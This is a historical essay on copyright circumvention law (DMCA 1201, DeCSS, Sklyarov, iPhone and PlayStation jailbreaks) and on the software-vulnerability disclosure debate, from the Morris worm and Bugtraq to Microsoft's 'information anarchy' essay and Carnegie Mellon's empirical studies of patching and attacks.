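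According to Goldman's *Warez Trading* (2004), Congress closed the gap in two ways with the No Electronic Theft Act of 1997. The act widened "financial gain" to include barter, which covered the crackers' system of trading uploads for downloads. It also made it a crime to copy or distribute works worth more than $1,000 in total within 180 days, whatever the motive. Goldman and Gladstone, in *'No Electronic Theft Act' Proves a Partial Success*, describe this as a shift in focus from the infringer's profits to the owner's losses. The groups regarded their refusal to take money as a mark of honour, but it no longer gave them any legal protection.

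On 11 December 2001, federal agents and their foreign partners carried out about 100 search warrants in three operations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Law Enforcement Targets International Internet Piracy Syndicates* (2001). For one of them, Operation Bandwidth, investigators had spent two years running their own pirate site, which more than 200 people used. The largest, Operation Buccaneer, targeted the leaders of groups including DrinkOrDie, which had released Windows 95 two weeks before Microsoft did. By October 2002, American courts had convicted 16 people and sentenced 13 of them to prison terms of up to 46 months. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Major Criminal IP Operations* describes these as the longest sentences for internet copyright piracy in U.S. history.

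Buccaneer ended DrinkOrDie. The United States had one of the group's leaders, Hew Griffiths, extradited from Australia and sentenced in 2007. But the department needed further large operations in 2004 and 2005. Eve, who follows the campaign up to 2020, compares the whole of it to whack-a-mole, since removing one group opened a place at the top of the rankings for another.

### Section 1201

By the time of the raids, Congress had also banned breaking digital locks, under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in October 1998. *A Road to No Warez* (Goldman, 2003) describes this ban as one of a series of protections that copyright owners sought from Congress in the late 1990s.

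Section 1201 distinguishes between locks that control access to a work, such as the scrambling on a DVD, and locks that prevent copying. It bans bypassing access locks and supplying tools to bypass either kind. A person can break the law by publishing a bypass program even if nobody uses it to infringe a copyright. Anyone who breaks the law deliberately and for financial gain risks up to five years in prison for a first offence.

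Congress included narrow exceptions for encryption research, security testing and making programs work together. An encryption researcher, for instance, must first make a good-faith effort to get permission. A court must also consider whether the researcher published the results in a way that advanced knowledge or helped infringers, and whether and when the researcher notified the copyright owner of them. In effect, the law favors researchers who tell the owner, but it doesn't require the owner to repair anything.

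The Librarian of Congress can grant further exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office. These cover only the person who breaks the lock, not anyone who supplies the tool, so people who cannot write their own tool may find an exemption hard to use.

### DeCSS and 2600 magazine

Film studios protected DVDs with the Content Scramble System, or CSS. The disc held a scrambled film, and each licensed player contained a secret key for unscrambling it. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, released DeCSS, a program that unscrambled the films without a licence. He had worked on it with two people he knew only online, and they had got a key from a software player whose maker had failed to hide it properly. Johansen said the aim was to watch DVDs on computers running Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player. The program could also make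 unprotected copies of films.

Eric Corley's magazine 2600 put DeCSS on its website that November. Eight studios sued in New York in January 2000. Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley to take down the program while the case continued. Corley complied, but he kept a list of links to other sites that had it and encouraged readers to make more copies.

Kaplan ruled for the studios in August 2000 and also banned the links. The defence had argued that an order was pointless because the program was already widely available. Kaplan answered that accepting this argument would let people escape the law by breaking it quickly and widely enough. An appeals court upheld the decision in November 2001. It accepted that code is speech, but held that Congress could regulate what code does when run.

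The decision kept DeCSS off one website, but the lawsuit had made the program famous, and people who had no interest in DVDs copied it as a protest. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, collected versions of it to show how hard it was to separate code from speech. One was a haiku poem that described the algorithm, and others were printed on T-shirts. A mathematician found a prime number that encoded the program.

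The studios could not repair CSS either. Replacing it would have made new discs unplayable on the machines people already owned, and cryptographers soon showed that CSS was weak enough to break without a stolen key. Free video players have included their own unscrambling code ever since. In Norway, prosecutors charged Johansen under a different law, and courts acquitted him twice in 2003, holding that he was entitled to watch discs he had bought.

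### Edward Felten and the music challenge

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to attack its proposed protections for digital music. Four of them were watermarks, faint signals hidden in a recording for a player to detect. SDMI offered up to $10,000 for a successful attack and gave entrants about three weeks.

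Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, entered with colleagues from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox. They reported that they had defeated all four watermarks. Claiming the money required signing a confidentiality agreement, so they turned the money down and wrote a research paper, which they planned to present at a conference in Pittsburgh in April 2001.

Earlier that month Felten received a letter from Matthew Oppenheim, an official of both SDMI and the Recording Industry Association of America, the record companies' trade body. Oppenheim warned that publishing the work went beyond what the challenge permitted and could expose the researchers to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The conference organisers and the researchers' employers also received warnings. On 26 April, the day of the talk, Felten announced that the team had withdrawn the paper.

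By then a leaked draft was on the web. The record industry said it had never intended to sue. In June Felten and his colleagues sued, with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, to establish their right to publish. They presented the paper in Washington in August without interference, and in November a judge dismissed their case because there was no longer a dispute.

The threat delayed the research's formal publication by less than four months and did nothing to protect the watermarks. SDMI suspended its work in May 2001 without agreeing on a complete system. But because the case was dismissed, researchers had no ruling to rely on if they were threatened again. Felten's team had a university's resources, free lawyers, and the owners' invitation to enter the contest. A hobbyist who received the same letter without those advantages might well have given up.

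### Dmitry Sklyarov and ElcomSoft

Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer at the Moscow company ElcomSoft, helped write a program that removed the restrictions from e-books in Adobe's format, so that buyers could copy them, print them or move them to another device. It worked only on books the user had a right to open. ElcomSoft sold it online for about $99, which was legal in Russia.

Adobe complained to the FBI. In July 2001 Sklyarov travelled to Las Vegas to speak about weaknesses in e-book security at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Agents arrested him at his hotel the day after the talk. Programmers protested outside Adobe's offices and called for a boycott. A week after the arrest, Adobe asked the government to release him, but prosecutors continued the case. Sklyarov spent about three weeks in custody and then had to stay in California on bail. In December prosecutors agreed to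 let him go home in return for his testimony in the case against ElcomSoft.

The company's trial took place in San Jose a year later. The judge told jurors that they could convict only if ElcomSoft had known that its conduct was illegal and had meant to break the law. On 17 December 2002 they acquitted it on every charge. The jury found that prosecutors had failed to prove intent, without deciding that the program was lawful. The verdict therefore gave other companies limited reassurance, particularly since the trial had made the law widely known among software firms.

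ElcomSoft had taken the program off the market before the arrest, and Sklyarov had already given his talk, so the prosecution came too late to keep either from the public. The prosecution had a clearer effect on other people's research. In August 2001 Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, announced that he had broken HDCP, Intel's system for protecting video sent from a player to a screen. He said he would not publish the details because he often travelled to the United States and did not want to be arrested there. Other researchers, including Scott Crosby and David Wagner, published their own attack on HDCP a few months later, so Intel gained almost nothing from Ferguson's silence.

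### iPhone jailbreaks and Apple's patches

The first iPhone went on sale in June 2007. It ran only Apple's software, and American buyers had to use AT&T as their carrier. Within weeks hobbyists had found ways to jailbreak it, which for a phone means removing the maker's software restrictions. In August George Hotz, a 17-year-old from New Jersey, published a method for using the phone with other carriers. He traded one of his unlocked iPhones for a sports car and three new iPhones.

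Most people who jailbroke a phone wanted programs that Apple did not offer. Jay Freeman, a programmer in California, released Cydia, an installer and later a shop for unofficial software, several months before Apple opened its App Store in July 2008. After the store opened, Apple still rejected many kinds of app. Freeman estimated in 2009 that about four million devices, a tenth of the total, had Cydia.

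A public jailbreak also discloses the flaw to the vendor, since Apple's engineers can analyze it. The clearest examples came from Nicholas Allegra, a young programmer from New York State who called himself Comex. In August 2010 he put a jailbreak on a website, JailbreakMe. When an iPhone owner visited the page on the phone and moved a slider, the site jailbroke the phone through a flaw in how it displayed PDF documents. Apple fixed the flaw in ten days. Allegra released another version in July 2011, which Apple patched in nine days.

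Attackers could have used the same flaw to take over the phone of anyone who opened a malicious web page, and the German government's computer security agency warned the public about it. Allegra offered a patch, but it worked only on jailbroken phones, so for nine days customers who had followed Apple's rules were less safe than those who had jailbroken their phones. This was an unusual case of full disclosure because the finder had a fix before the vendor did and most users could not install it.

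Other flaws lasted longer because they were in the first code that an iPhone runs when it starts. This code is built permanently into the chip, so Apple can correct a mistake there only in the next model. Jailbreakers treated these flaws as worth saving. In October 2010, a group called the Chronic Dev Team was about to release a jailbreak based on one of them when Hotz released his own, which used a different one. The group quickly rebuilt its tool around Hotz's flaw and kept its own back, since publishing both would have shown Apple two mistakes to correct instead of one. Hotz had won the race, much as a cracking group would have, but crackers never needed to hold anything back as his rivals did, because a cracked game stayed cracked.

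### The 2010 exemption and Sony's lawsuit

The Electronic Frontier Foundation asked for an exemption from section 1201 for phone owners. Apple opposed it, arguing among other things that people with modified phones might be able to disrupt cellular networks. The Copyright Office found that Apple's objections had more to do with its business model than with copyright, and in July 2010 the Librarian of Congress granted the exemption for owners who wanted to run lawfully obtained programs.

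The exemption did not cover people who distributed jailbreaks. They continued to do so, and Apple responded with patches instead of lawsuits. The Librarian of Congress refused to extend the exemption to tablets in 2012, but added tablets and smart televisions in 2015 and voice assistants in 2018.

The 2015 rules also exempted good-faith security research on consumer devices, cars and some medical devices, though most of this exemption took effect a year later. Researchers had to work in a controlled environment and break no other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The 2018 version dropped the list of devices and the controlled-environment requirement, but still gave no right to distribute tools. In 2024, the Copyright Office declined to recommend a similar exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI models.

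Game consoles had no exemption in 2010. Sony's PlayStation 3 originally let owners install Linux, but Sony removed the feature in April 2010, after Hotz announced that he had found a way into the machine. The removal angered skilled hobbyists and gave them a reason to attack the rest of the console's security. In December a group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had made a basic error in the digital signatures that identified approved software. Each signature needed a new random number, but Sony used the same one every time, which let outsiders calculate the secret key. A few days later Hotz published another important key, and then a jailbreak.

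Sony sued Hotz in January 2011 under section 1201 and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The court ordered him to remove the material and hand over his computer equipment, and later allowed Sony to obtain records of who had visited his website. They settled at the end of March. Hotz admitted nothing but accepted a permanent order not to tamper with Sony's products again.

The lawsuit silenced Hotz, but the key stayed in circulation. In February an employee running the Twitter account of a character from Sony's advertisements had reposted it, apparently by mistake. In April the activist network Anonymous attacked Sony's websites in support of Hotz. Later that month unidentified intruders stole details of about 77 million PlayStation accounts, though nobody has shown that they were connected to the dispute.

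Apple instead hired its best-known jailbreaker, Allegra. In August 2011, shortly after Forbes published his real name, he announced that he would be an intern at Apple. JailbreakMe had no further major versions. His job ended about a year later, when he failed to answer an email about continuing it. Hiring him cost Apple much less than a lawsuit and removed a talented opponent for a while, but other jailbreakers soon took his place. In February 2013 a team called evad3rs released a new jailbreak, and according to Freeman's figures nearly seven million devices had used it within four days.

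### Prices and the decline of public jailbreaks

Allegra had given JailbreakMe away, but similar jailbreaks later became extremely valuable. In September 2015 Zerodium, a company that bought exploits and sold them to government customers, offered $1 million for a jailbreak of the new iOS 9 that worked remotely, through a web page or a message, and survived a restart. In November it announced that one team had qualified. In 2016 Apple started paying people who found security flaws, at first only those it invited.

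| Date | Top offer for an iPhone exploit | Public jailbreaks around that time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Zerodium, $1 million | iOS 9, within a month of its release |
| August 2016 | Apple, $200,000, by invitation | iOS 9.3.3, then the current version |
| September 2016 | Zerodium, $1.5 million | Early versions of iOS 10, some months later |
| January 2019 | Zerodium, $2 million | Early versions of iOS 12 |
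| December 2019 | Apple, $1 million, open to everyone | All versions of iOS 13 then available, on the iPhone X and older models |
| November 2025 | Apple, $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses | None for iPhones on iOS 26, the current version |

The dates only loosely support the idea that money bought up the jailbreaks. Hobbyists went on releasing them for five years after Zerodium's first offer, and in May 2020 a tool called unc0ver worked on every iPhone with the newest software. Apple repaired the flaw about a week later. Zerodium also offered its top prices for ways to break into a stranger's phone from a distance, which most jailbreakers did not have. A jailbreaker usually has the phone in hand and can connect it to a computer, and a flaw that only works by cable is worth far less to a spy.

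Prices did not always rise. Zerodium cut one of its iPhone prices in September 2019, and its chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, complained that the market was flooded with iPhone exploits. In May 2020 the company stopped buying several types for a few months because it had too many. iPhones evidently still had flaws to find, but more of them were going to private buyers than to the public, which is some evidence that payment drew them away from public release. The wider exploit market had other buyers, and a finder who sold to one normally had to keep the flaw secret.

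Demand from phone owners was fading over the same period. Apple gradually added many of the features that people had jailbroken phones to get, including better notifications, quick access to settings and other companies' keyboards. In 2017 Freeman told the news site Motherboard that users now got only minor modifications for their trouble. He ended purchases through Cydia's shop in December 2018, saying that it was losing money. The fall in demand made jailbreaking less rewarding for people who did it for an audience or for donations, but it cannot explain why buyers with no interest in these features were offering ten times what Apple paid.

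Better security explains more of the pattern. An early jailbreak might need only one or two flaws, but a modern one has to combine several, because Apple has separated the parts of the system so that breaking one does not give control of the rest. From 2018 its new chips also checked many of the memory addresses that a program used, which blocked a common way of taking control. The last major flaw that helped jailbreakers was a permanent one in the chip, which a researcher called axi0mX published in September 2019. It affected models only up to the iPhone X. Apple dropped support for that phone with iOS 17 in 2023, and iOS 17 had no public jailbreak on any iPhone during its year as the current version.

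Well-funded attackers could still break into iPhones. In June 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that it had found spyware on its employees' iPhones. The attackers had used four previously unknown flaws, and the attack required no action from the victims. A hobbyist could hardly assemble a chain like that, and anyone who could had several potential buyers. Stronger security therefore seems to have made free releases rarer and exploits more expensive, with the remaining exploits going to those who would pay for them.

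The flaws Apple pays for at least get fixed. In October 2025, when it announced the increase to $2 million, Apple said it had paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since opening the programme to everyone. A government that buys an exploit for spying wants the flaw left unfixed, because the exploit becomes worthless once Apple finds out about it.

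## Full disclosure of software flaws

When an iPhone jailbreak became public, Apple learned what to repair, which most jailbreakers saw as an unwelcome side effect. In ordinary software, some people published the flaws they found in order to get them repaired. They started doing this in the 1990s because they had lost patience with the private reporting system that the American government had set up after the first major internet worm.

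### The Morris worm and CERT

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one on the internet, which then mainly connected universities, laboratories and military sites. GAO's *Internet Computer Virus* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, describes four ways in which the worm spread. The worm used a debugging feature in sendmail, the standard program for delivering mail, and a flaw in fingerd, a program that gave out public information about users. It also guessed passwords, and it moved between machines that were set up to accept each other's users without a password.

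By the next morning the worm was on thousands of computers. It destroyed no files, but it slowed the machines, and staff lost days of work. Newspapers reported about 6,000 infections. That figure was based on the assumption that every site was as badly affected as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the worm had infected a tenth of the machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users around the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more likely.

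Programmers at Berkeley, who maintained the affected version of the Unix operating system, posted fixes for both programs by late the following night. Distributing them was harder. Users did not know whom to tell about the worm, and many sites disconnected themselves, which kept the worm out but cut them off from news of the fixes. Researchers at Los Alamos received conflicting fixes and had no Unix expert to choose between them. According to Make Tech Easier, several vendors still had no patch almost a month later.

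At a meeting on 8 November, researchers and officials called for a central place to report problems and get solutions. In December DARPA (1988), the Pentagon's research agency, announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, whose coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University became known as CERT/CC. Its main job was to handle emergencies, but DARPA also wanted it to be a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a judge sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine.

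The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) later described in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, how CERT/CC checked each report, told the vendor in private, and published the details once a fix was available. He pointed out that this gave vendors no reason to hurry, because a flaw without a fix stayed secret. Many flaws went unrepaired for years, and some vendors threatened finders who wanted to publish. Schneier was arguing for full disclosure when he wrote this, but system administrators had made similar complaints at the time.

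### Bugtraq and the case for publishing

In early 1994 CERT/CC warned that intruders were recording passwords sent over the network, and that tens of thousands of sites were affected. One administrator complained on a mailing list that he had described the method to CERT/CC seven months earlier. Hawkinson (1994) replied in *Re: If Orson Welles were only alive...* that intruders had attacked his site the same way the previous October. The site had announced the attack publicly, against CERT/CC's advice, and many other administrators wrote back that they had been attacked too. The intruders had other ways to capture passwords, so an earlier warning might not have kept them out, but administrators would have known to look for them.

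Hawkinson recommended a new mailing list called Bugtraq, which Scott Chasin had started in late 1993. Chasin intended it for detailed discussion of security holes in Unix: "what they are, how to exploit, and what to do to fix them." According to its description, the list was not about breaking into systems, but anyone could subscribe, including people who did.

Bugtraq subscribers had a practical reason for wanting exploits. Dozens of companies sold versions of Unix that shared old code, and a CERT/CC advisory typically named the vendors that had a patch but did not explain the flaw. An administrator whose system was not on the list could not tell whether it was safe. In *Pro Disclosure*, a message to Bugtraq, Corey (1994) preferred the advisories of 8lgm, a British hacker group, because they explained how to reproduce a flaw, so administrators could test their own machines. Corey also gave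 the example of a sendmail hole that had long been known but remained through many versions of the program. The maintainers fixed it very quickly once somebody posted instructions for using it.

Subscribers to the list disagreed about whether CERT/CC was useful. One argued that hiding a bug from administrators was irresponsible once many people were exploiting it. Simmons (1994), in *Re: Pro Disclosure*, agreed that this was why Bugtraq existed, but thought that CERT/CC did a different job and that administrators were better off with it than without it.

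That December, a subscriber objected that intruders were using 8lgm's advisories to take over machines and wipe files, which nobody could do with a notice from CERT/CC. In *Re: Security through obscurity, etc.*, Matthews (1994) replied that if intruders alone had the exploits, CERT/CC would learn about them after the damage was done. Neither could say how many break-ins the published exploits had caused or prevented, and researchers first tried to measure this a decade later.

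By 1999 Bugtraq belonged to SecurityFocus, a company that ran several security lists. Rauch (1999), one of the company's founders, defended Bugtraq in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*. Attackers often had an exploit for months or years before anyone told the vendor, although Bugtraq's critics assumed that an honest finder was the first to discover a flaw. Exploits also tended to surface while vendors were still working on a patch. Rauch inferred from this that different people often found the same flaw independently, and argued that users were better off knowing about a danger even when they could not yet fix it.

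Rauch admitted that publication put dangerous code into irresponsible hands. He argued that the benefits were greater, but his evidence was weaker than his argument. He cited a recent exploit for Microsoft's web server that had led to few attacks, although millions of machines were vulnerable. He also credited open discussion with teaching programmers to avoid buffer overruns, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and the excess can overwrite its memory with an attacker's instructions. Rauch wrote that new exploits of this type had slowed from ten a week to a trickle. Within four years, two of the fastest worms in history had spread through buffer overruns, one of them in that same web server.

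Bugtraq was milder than its reputation. Its moderators encouraged people to tell the vendor before posting, many did, and posters supplied their own patches and workarounds even more often than exploits. Some subscribers thought it had become too mild. In July 2002 Len Rose, whom federal prosecutors had pursued in the early 1990s over copied AT&T source code, announced a rival list called Full-Disclosure. In *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure*, Rose (2002) complained that Bugtraq had changed for the worse since Chasin handed it over, and promised unmoderated discussion. The new list often carried exploits for flaws that vendors had not yet fixed. A week or so after the announcement, the security company Symantec agreed to buy SecurityFocus, and Bugtraq with it.

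### Hackers who wanted silence

Hackers who had traded flaws privately before Bugtraq also disliked these lists. According to an update to flyingpenguin's blog post *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure*, CERT/CC made this trade harder, but Bugtraq shut it down because reporting a flaw there was so easy. A flaw that a trader had saved for months could lose its value overnight if somebody else posted it. The iPhone jailbreakers who withheld their second flaw in 2010 had the same worry, though they planned to publish it eventually.

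From about 1999 some hackers organised against publishing software flaws, under the name Antisec, short for anti-security. In public they argued that every exploit posted on Bugtraq gave unskilled teenagers a weapon, and that security companies published flaws to frighten people into buying their products. They also had a selfish reason, since patches would stop them from using the flaws themselves. In 2002 a group opposed to disclosure, calling itself ~el8, broke into the computers of well-known security researchers and published their private files. In 2009 hackers using the Antisec name replaced pictures on the image-hosting site ImageShack with a manifesto against full disclosure.

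Their anger is decent evidence for one of Rauch's claims, that skilled intruders often knew about a flaw before the public did, since people with nothing to lose from publication would hardly have gone to so much trouble. But it shows little about the unskilled attackers Microsoft complained about, who had no exploits until somebody posted them.

### "Information anarchy"

In October 2001 Scott Culp, manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, published the essay *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* on the company's website. Culp (2001) named five worms from the previous year: Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. All of them exploited flaws for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions. They used the published techniques, and some copied the file names and code exactly. Culp concluded that security researchers had armed the criminals.

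Culp wanted people who found a flaw to tell the vendor first and then, when a patch was ready, publish which products were affected, how serious the flaw was and how to fix it, but no instructions for exploiting it. Supporters of full disclosure had said that the details helped administrators protect themselves, pushed users to act and put pressure on vendors. Culp answered that an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the attack works, much as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. As for pushing users to act, few had installed the patches that vendors released long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before. He also warned that if openness always led to attacks, vendors would have to find other ways to protect customers. He accepted that clever people would still write worms without published instructions, but thought that novices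 would find it harder.

Large companies and security vendors liked the essay and nearly everyone else attacked it, according to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001), which was hostile to Microsoft.

Schneier's reply the following month began with what he called the window of exposure, which can be drawn as a graph of the danger from a flaw over time. The danger is low while nobody knows about the flaw, and it grows as word spreads. It jumps when someone writes an automatic tool, because people can then attack without skill. A patch lowers the danger, but never to zero, since many people do not install it. The total harm is the area under the line. Culp's approach is meant to keep the line low by limiting who knows how to attack, while full disclosure is meant to shorten it by forcing an earlier patch.

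Schneier thought that experience favoured disclosure. He wrote that in about eight years it had led an industry that used to ignore flaws to fix them as fast as it could. He also defended publishing demonstration code, which Culp most wanted to suppress. Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema, and Schneier replied that there really was a fire. If a finder published only a vague description, the vendor could deny that the flaw existed, and if the finder added a technical explanation but no code, the vendor could call the flaw theoretical. Schneier accused Microsoft of doing both. Code also let outsiders check whether a patch worked.

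The two men agreed on more than this exchange suggests. Schneier wanted finders to give the vendor a few weeks' notice. He opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that were hard to repair, such as air traffic control, and he called it irresponsible, possibly criminal, to hand out attack tools that anyone could use. They still disagreed about demonstration code, which programmers can study but worm authors can also copy. Marcus Ranum, a well-known firewall designer, wanted a stricter approach. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* quotes him calling the makers of hacking tools "weapons dealers". Elias Levy of SecurityFocus told the same reporter that full disclosure had gone from an extreme view to the accepted one in ten years, but that exploits were still its most contentious part.

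### Code Red and SQL Slammer

Code Red was the first worm on Culp's list. It exploited a buffer overrun that the security company eEye had found in Microsoft's IIS web server and reported privately. On 18 June 2001 Microsoft released a patch and eEye published a detailed technical account. eEye withheld its own working exploit, but another programmer soon posted one.

The first version of the worm appeared in mid-July and spread slowly because every copy tried the same sequence of addresses. On 19 July a corrected version infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, according to David Moore and colleagues at the internet research centre CAIDA. It defaced websites and then tried to flood the White House's site with traffic. The patch had been available for 31 days. Many victims were small businesses and home users, and some did not know they had a web server, because Windows 2000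 Server installed one by default.

The SQL Slammer worm exploited another buffer overrun, this time in Microsoft's database software. David Litchfield, a British researcher, reported the flaw, and Microsoft released a patch on 24 July 2002. About a week later, Litchfield demonstrated an exploit at the Black Hat security conference and made the code public. The worm appeared on 25 January 2003, six months after the patch. It was so small that it fitted into a single packet of data, and it reached about 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 computers. It did not damage their files, but its traffic put thousands of cash machines out of service and disrupted airline bookings and an emergency call centre near Seattle.

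Again, many people did not know they had anything to patch, because other companies had built a small version of the database into their products. Administrators who did know had to install the original patch by hand. Microsoft itself had not patched all its machines, and the worm got into its internal network.

Litchfield acknowledged that the worm's author had used his code as a template. He thought someone that skilled could have written the worm without it, but said he would have to reconsider publishing exploits.

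Slammer therefore supports Culp's claim that worm authors copied published code, and both Slammer and Code Red support his claim that publication did not persuade users to protect themselves. But neither case was full disclosure in the strict sense, because both finders went to the vendor first and the public learned about each flaw on the day its patch came out. Culp could have changed only how much detail was published with the patch or soon after. Microsoft was proposing to keep details private for 30 days, a period that would have ended one day before the main Code Red outbreak and five months before Slammer. Attackers could also work out what Microsoft had changed by comparing a patched file with the old one, so withholding the details might have delayed them by less than 30 days.

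The victims were vulnerable mainly because they had not installed patches. Microsoft addressed this without requiring anything of the people who found the flaws. In October 2003 it began releasing patches on a fixed day each month, and in 2004 it released an update to Windows XP that prompted users to turn on automatic installation.

### Deadlines

While Culp and Schneier argued, others were writing rules for how long a finder should wait before publishing. One of the first was RFPolicy, released in 2000 by a hacker who called himself Rain Forest Puppy. Finders' main complaint had been that vendors did not respond, so the policy let a finder publish if the vendor did not answer a report within five working days or later stopped communicating. A vendor that kept in touch and gave good reasons could have more time, and was expected to credit the finder. The policy set no deadline for the repair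 itself, leaving the finder and vendor to negotiate it.

In October 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would no longer wait for a fix before publishing a flaw. It would publish 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not the vendor had a patch, with exceptions for unusually serious threats and for problems that needed more time. It would still not publish exploits. The new policy was a large concession to Bugtraq's supporters, who had set out to bypass CERT/CC. Schneier welcomed the deadline but objected that paying subscribers got the information immediately, which created a group of insiders.

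In February 2002, Steve Christey of MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE catalogue, and Chris Wysopal of the security company @stake tried to turn these customs into an internet standard by submitting a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical rules. They withdrew it within weeks, after members objected that the body should not write rules for people's conduct.

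Microsoft had meanwhile started work on its own reporting standard. eWeek's *Microsofts Grand Security Plan* (2001) reports that the company presented its plan at a conference in November 2001, drawing both criticism and praise. The companies behind the plan, joined by others including Oracle and Symantec, became the Organization for Internet Safety in 2002. In July 2003 the group published guidelines that borrowed much from the withdrawn draft.

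| Rules | Vendor's first reply | Time for a repair | Release of details |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFPolicy, 2000 | 5 working days | Open to negotiation | When the vendor is ready, or stops communicating |
| CERT/CC, October 2000 | No set limit | 45 days | After 45 days, but never exploits |
| Christey–Wysopal draft, February 2002 | 7 days | 30 days, if possible | After a further grace period for users |
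| Organization for Internet Safety, July 2003 | 7 days | 30 days, as a target | 30 days after the fix |

The later rules added a delay for users, who needed time to install a patch before attackers had the details. This was a better response to Code Red than the earlier deadlines were. But the 2003 guidelines also made the repair date a target that vendor and finder could extend, and the organisation had no way to enforce it. Independent finders had little part in writing the guidelines, and many resented the term "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who disclosed flaws differently was irresponsible. Microsoft itself switched to the term "coordinated" disclosure in 2010.

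No single set of rules won, but most were versions of coordinated disclosure with a time limit. The threat of publication put much of the same pressure on vendors to fix flaws as publication on Bugtraq had. Google's fixed 90-day deadline later became the best-known version. The mailing lists became less important. John Cartwright closed Full-Disclosure in March 2014 after a member of the security community demanded that he delete old messages, but Gordon Lyon, a programmer who already archived the list, restarted it within a week. Bugtraq stopped carrying new messages in 2020.

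### How much disclosure speeds up patches

Both sides in 2001 made factual claims that nobody had tested. Over the next few years, Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, where CERT/CC was based, tested two of these claims by studying whether disclosure makes vendors patch flaws faster and whether it leads to more attacks.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to estimate how publicly disclosing a flaw changed the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment. It reported that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The final version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), gives a similar estimate, with disclosure making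 a patch nearly two and a half times as likely. Most vendors would have patched eventually, so the increase reflects earlier patches rather than two and a half times as many repaired flaws.

They also found that vendors responded faster to severe flaws, that open-source projects responded faster than closed-source vendors, and that vendors responded more slowly when CERT/CC was not involved. The last result suggests that a respected intermediary can get a vendor's attention as well as a public post can. Vendors also had money at stake. Telang and Sunil Wattal found that a vendor's share price tended to fall when someone disclosed a flaw in its products.

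The main difficulty in measuring whether public disclosure speeds up repairs is that finders choose which flaws to publish. A finder might keep a dangerous flaw private and publish a minor one, and vendors would repair the dangerous one first regardless. Consistent with this, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (The Shape of Code, 2016), a re-analysis of data from 2001 to 2003, found that publicly disclosed flaws took longer to repair than private ones in the raw figures. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concluded that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to repair on average, and 63% longer in a revised model.

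These percentages deserve little weight. The first model explained only about 15% of the variation, and its printed output is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. In this kind of model, a positive number means that patches arrive sooner, and the number for private disclosure is positive. Either the two labels were swapped in the data or the author misread the result. The Carnegie Mellon estimate is better, although it also depends on how well the adjustments capture the finders' choices.

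If publishing a flaw makes vendors patch faster but also helps attackers, the best policy should lie between instant disclosure and permanent secrecy. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, models this trade-off mathematically. A public body sets a protected period before disclosure, and the vendor then decides how fast to patch. A vendor left alone takes longer than is good for its customers, because they bear most of the losses from an attack. A shorter period makes it patch sooner. In the model, the best policy is to disclose after a delay, as CERT/CC was already doing. The right length for that delay depends on how much attacks increase when a flaw becomes public.

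### What disclosure does to attacks

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) tried to measure how disclosure affects the number of attacks. They used 14 honeypots, computers that do no real work, so almost anything reaching them is an attack. They picked 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public database and looked for attempts to exploit them during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. At any given time, each vulnerability was either secret, published without a patch, or patched. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of them.

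The simplest test compared the change in attacks on published flaws with the change in attacks on flaws that were still secret. Publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public then reduced attacks by 0.48 a day. When a patch revealed a flaw that had been secret, attacks rose by 0.25 a day, but that figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

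The 0.74 average is less reliable than it looks. It combines eight comparisons of consecutive periods. The first three gave increases of 2.58, 1.66 and 1.87, each with a standard error of about 2, and the other five were all close to zero. In the first comparison, nearly all of the effect came from a sudden fall in attacks on secret flaws rather than a rise in attacks on published ones.

Other methods gave different estimates. When the researchers allowed for lasting differences between the flaws, publication added only 0.11 attacks a day, and a patch for a published flaw added another 0.17. When they also allowed for the time since publication, a patch reduced attacks by about 31 a day, which is hard to believe because published flaws without a patch attracted an average of 0.45 attacks a day. The estimates fairly consistently show that publication increases attacks, but the size of the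 increase varies, and it is unclear whether patches increase or reduce attacks.

When a flaw was published without a patch, the first attack came 40 days later on average, but when a patch came out at the same time, it came after 16 days. This fits the history of the worms. The researchers took it to mean that attackers learn from patches. If so, Culp's proposal to publish the patch and withhold the instructions would reveal some of the information it is meant to protect.

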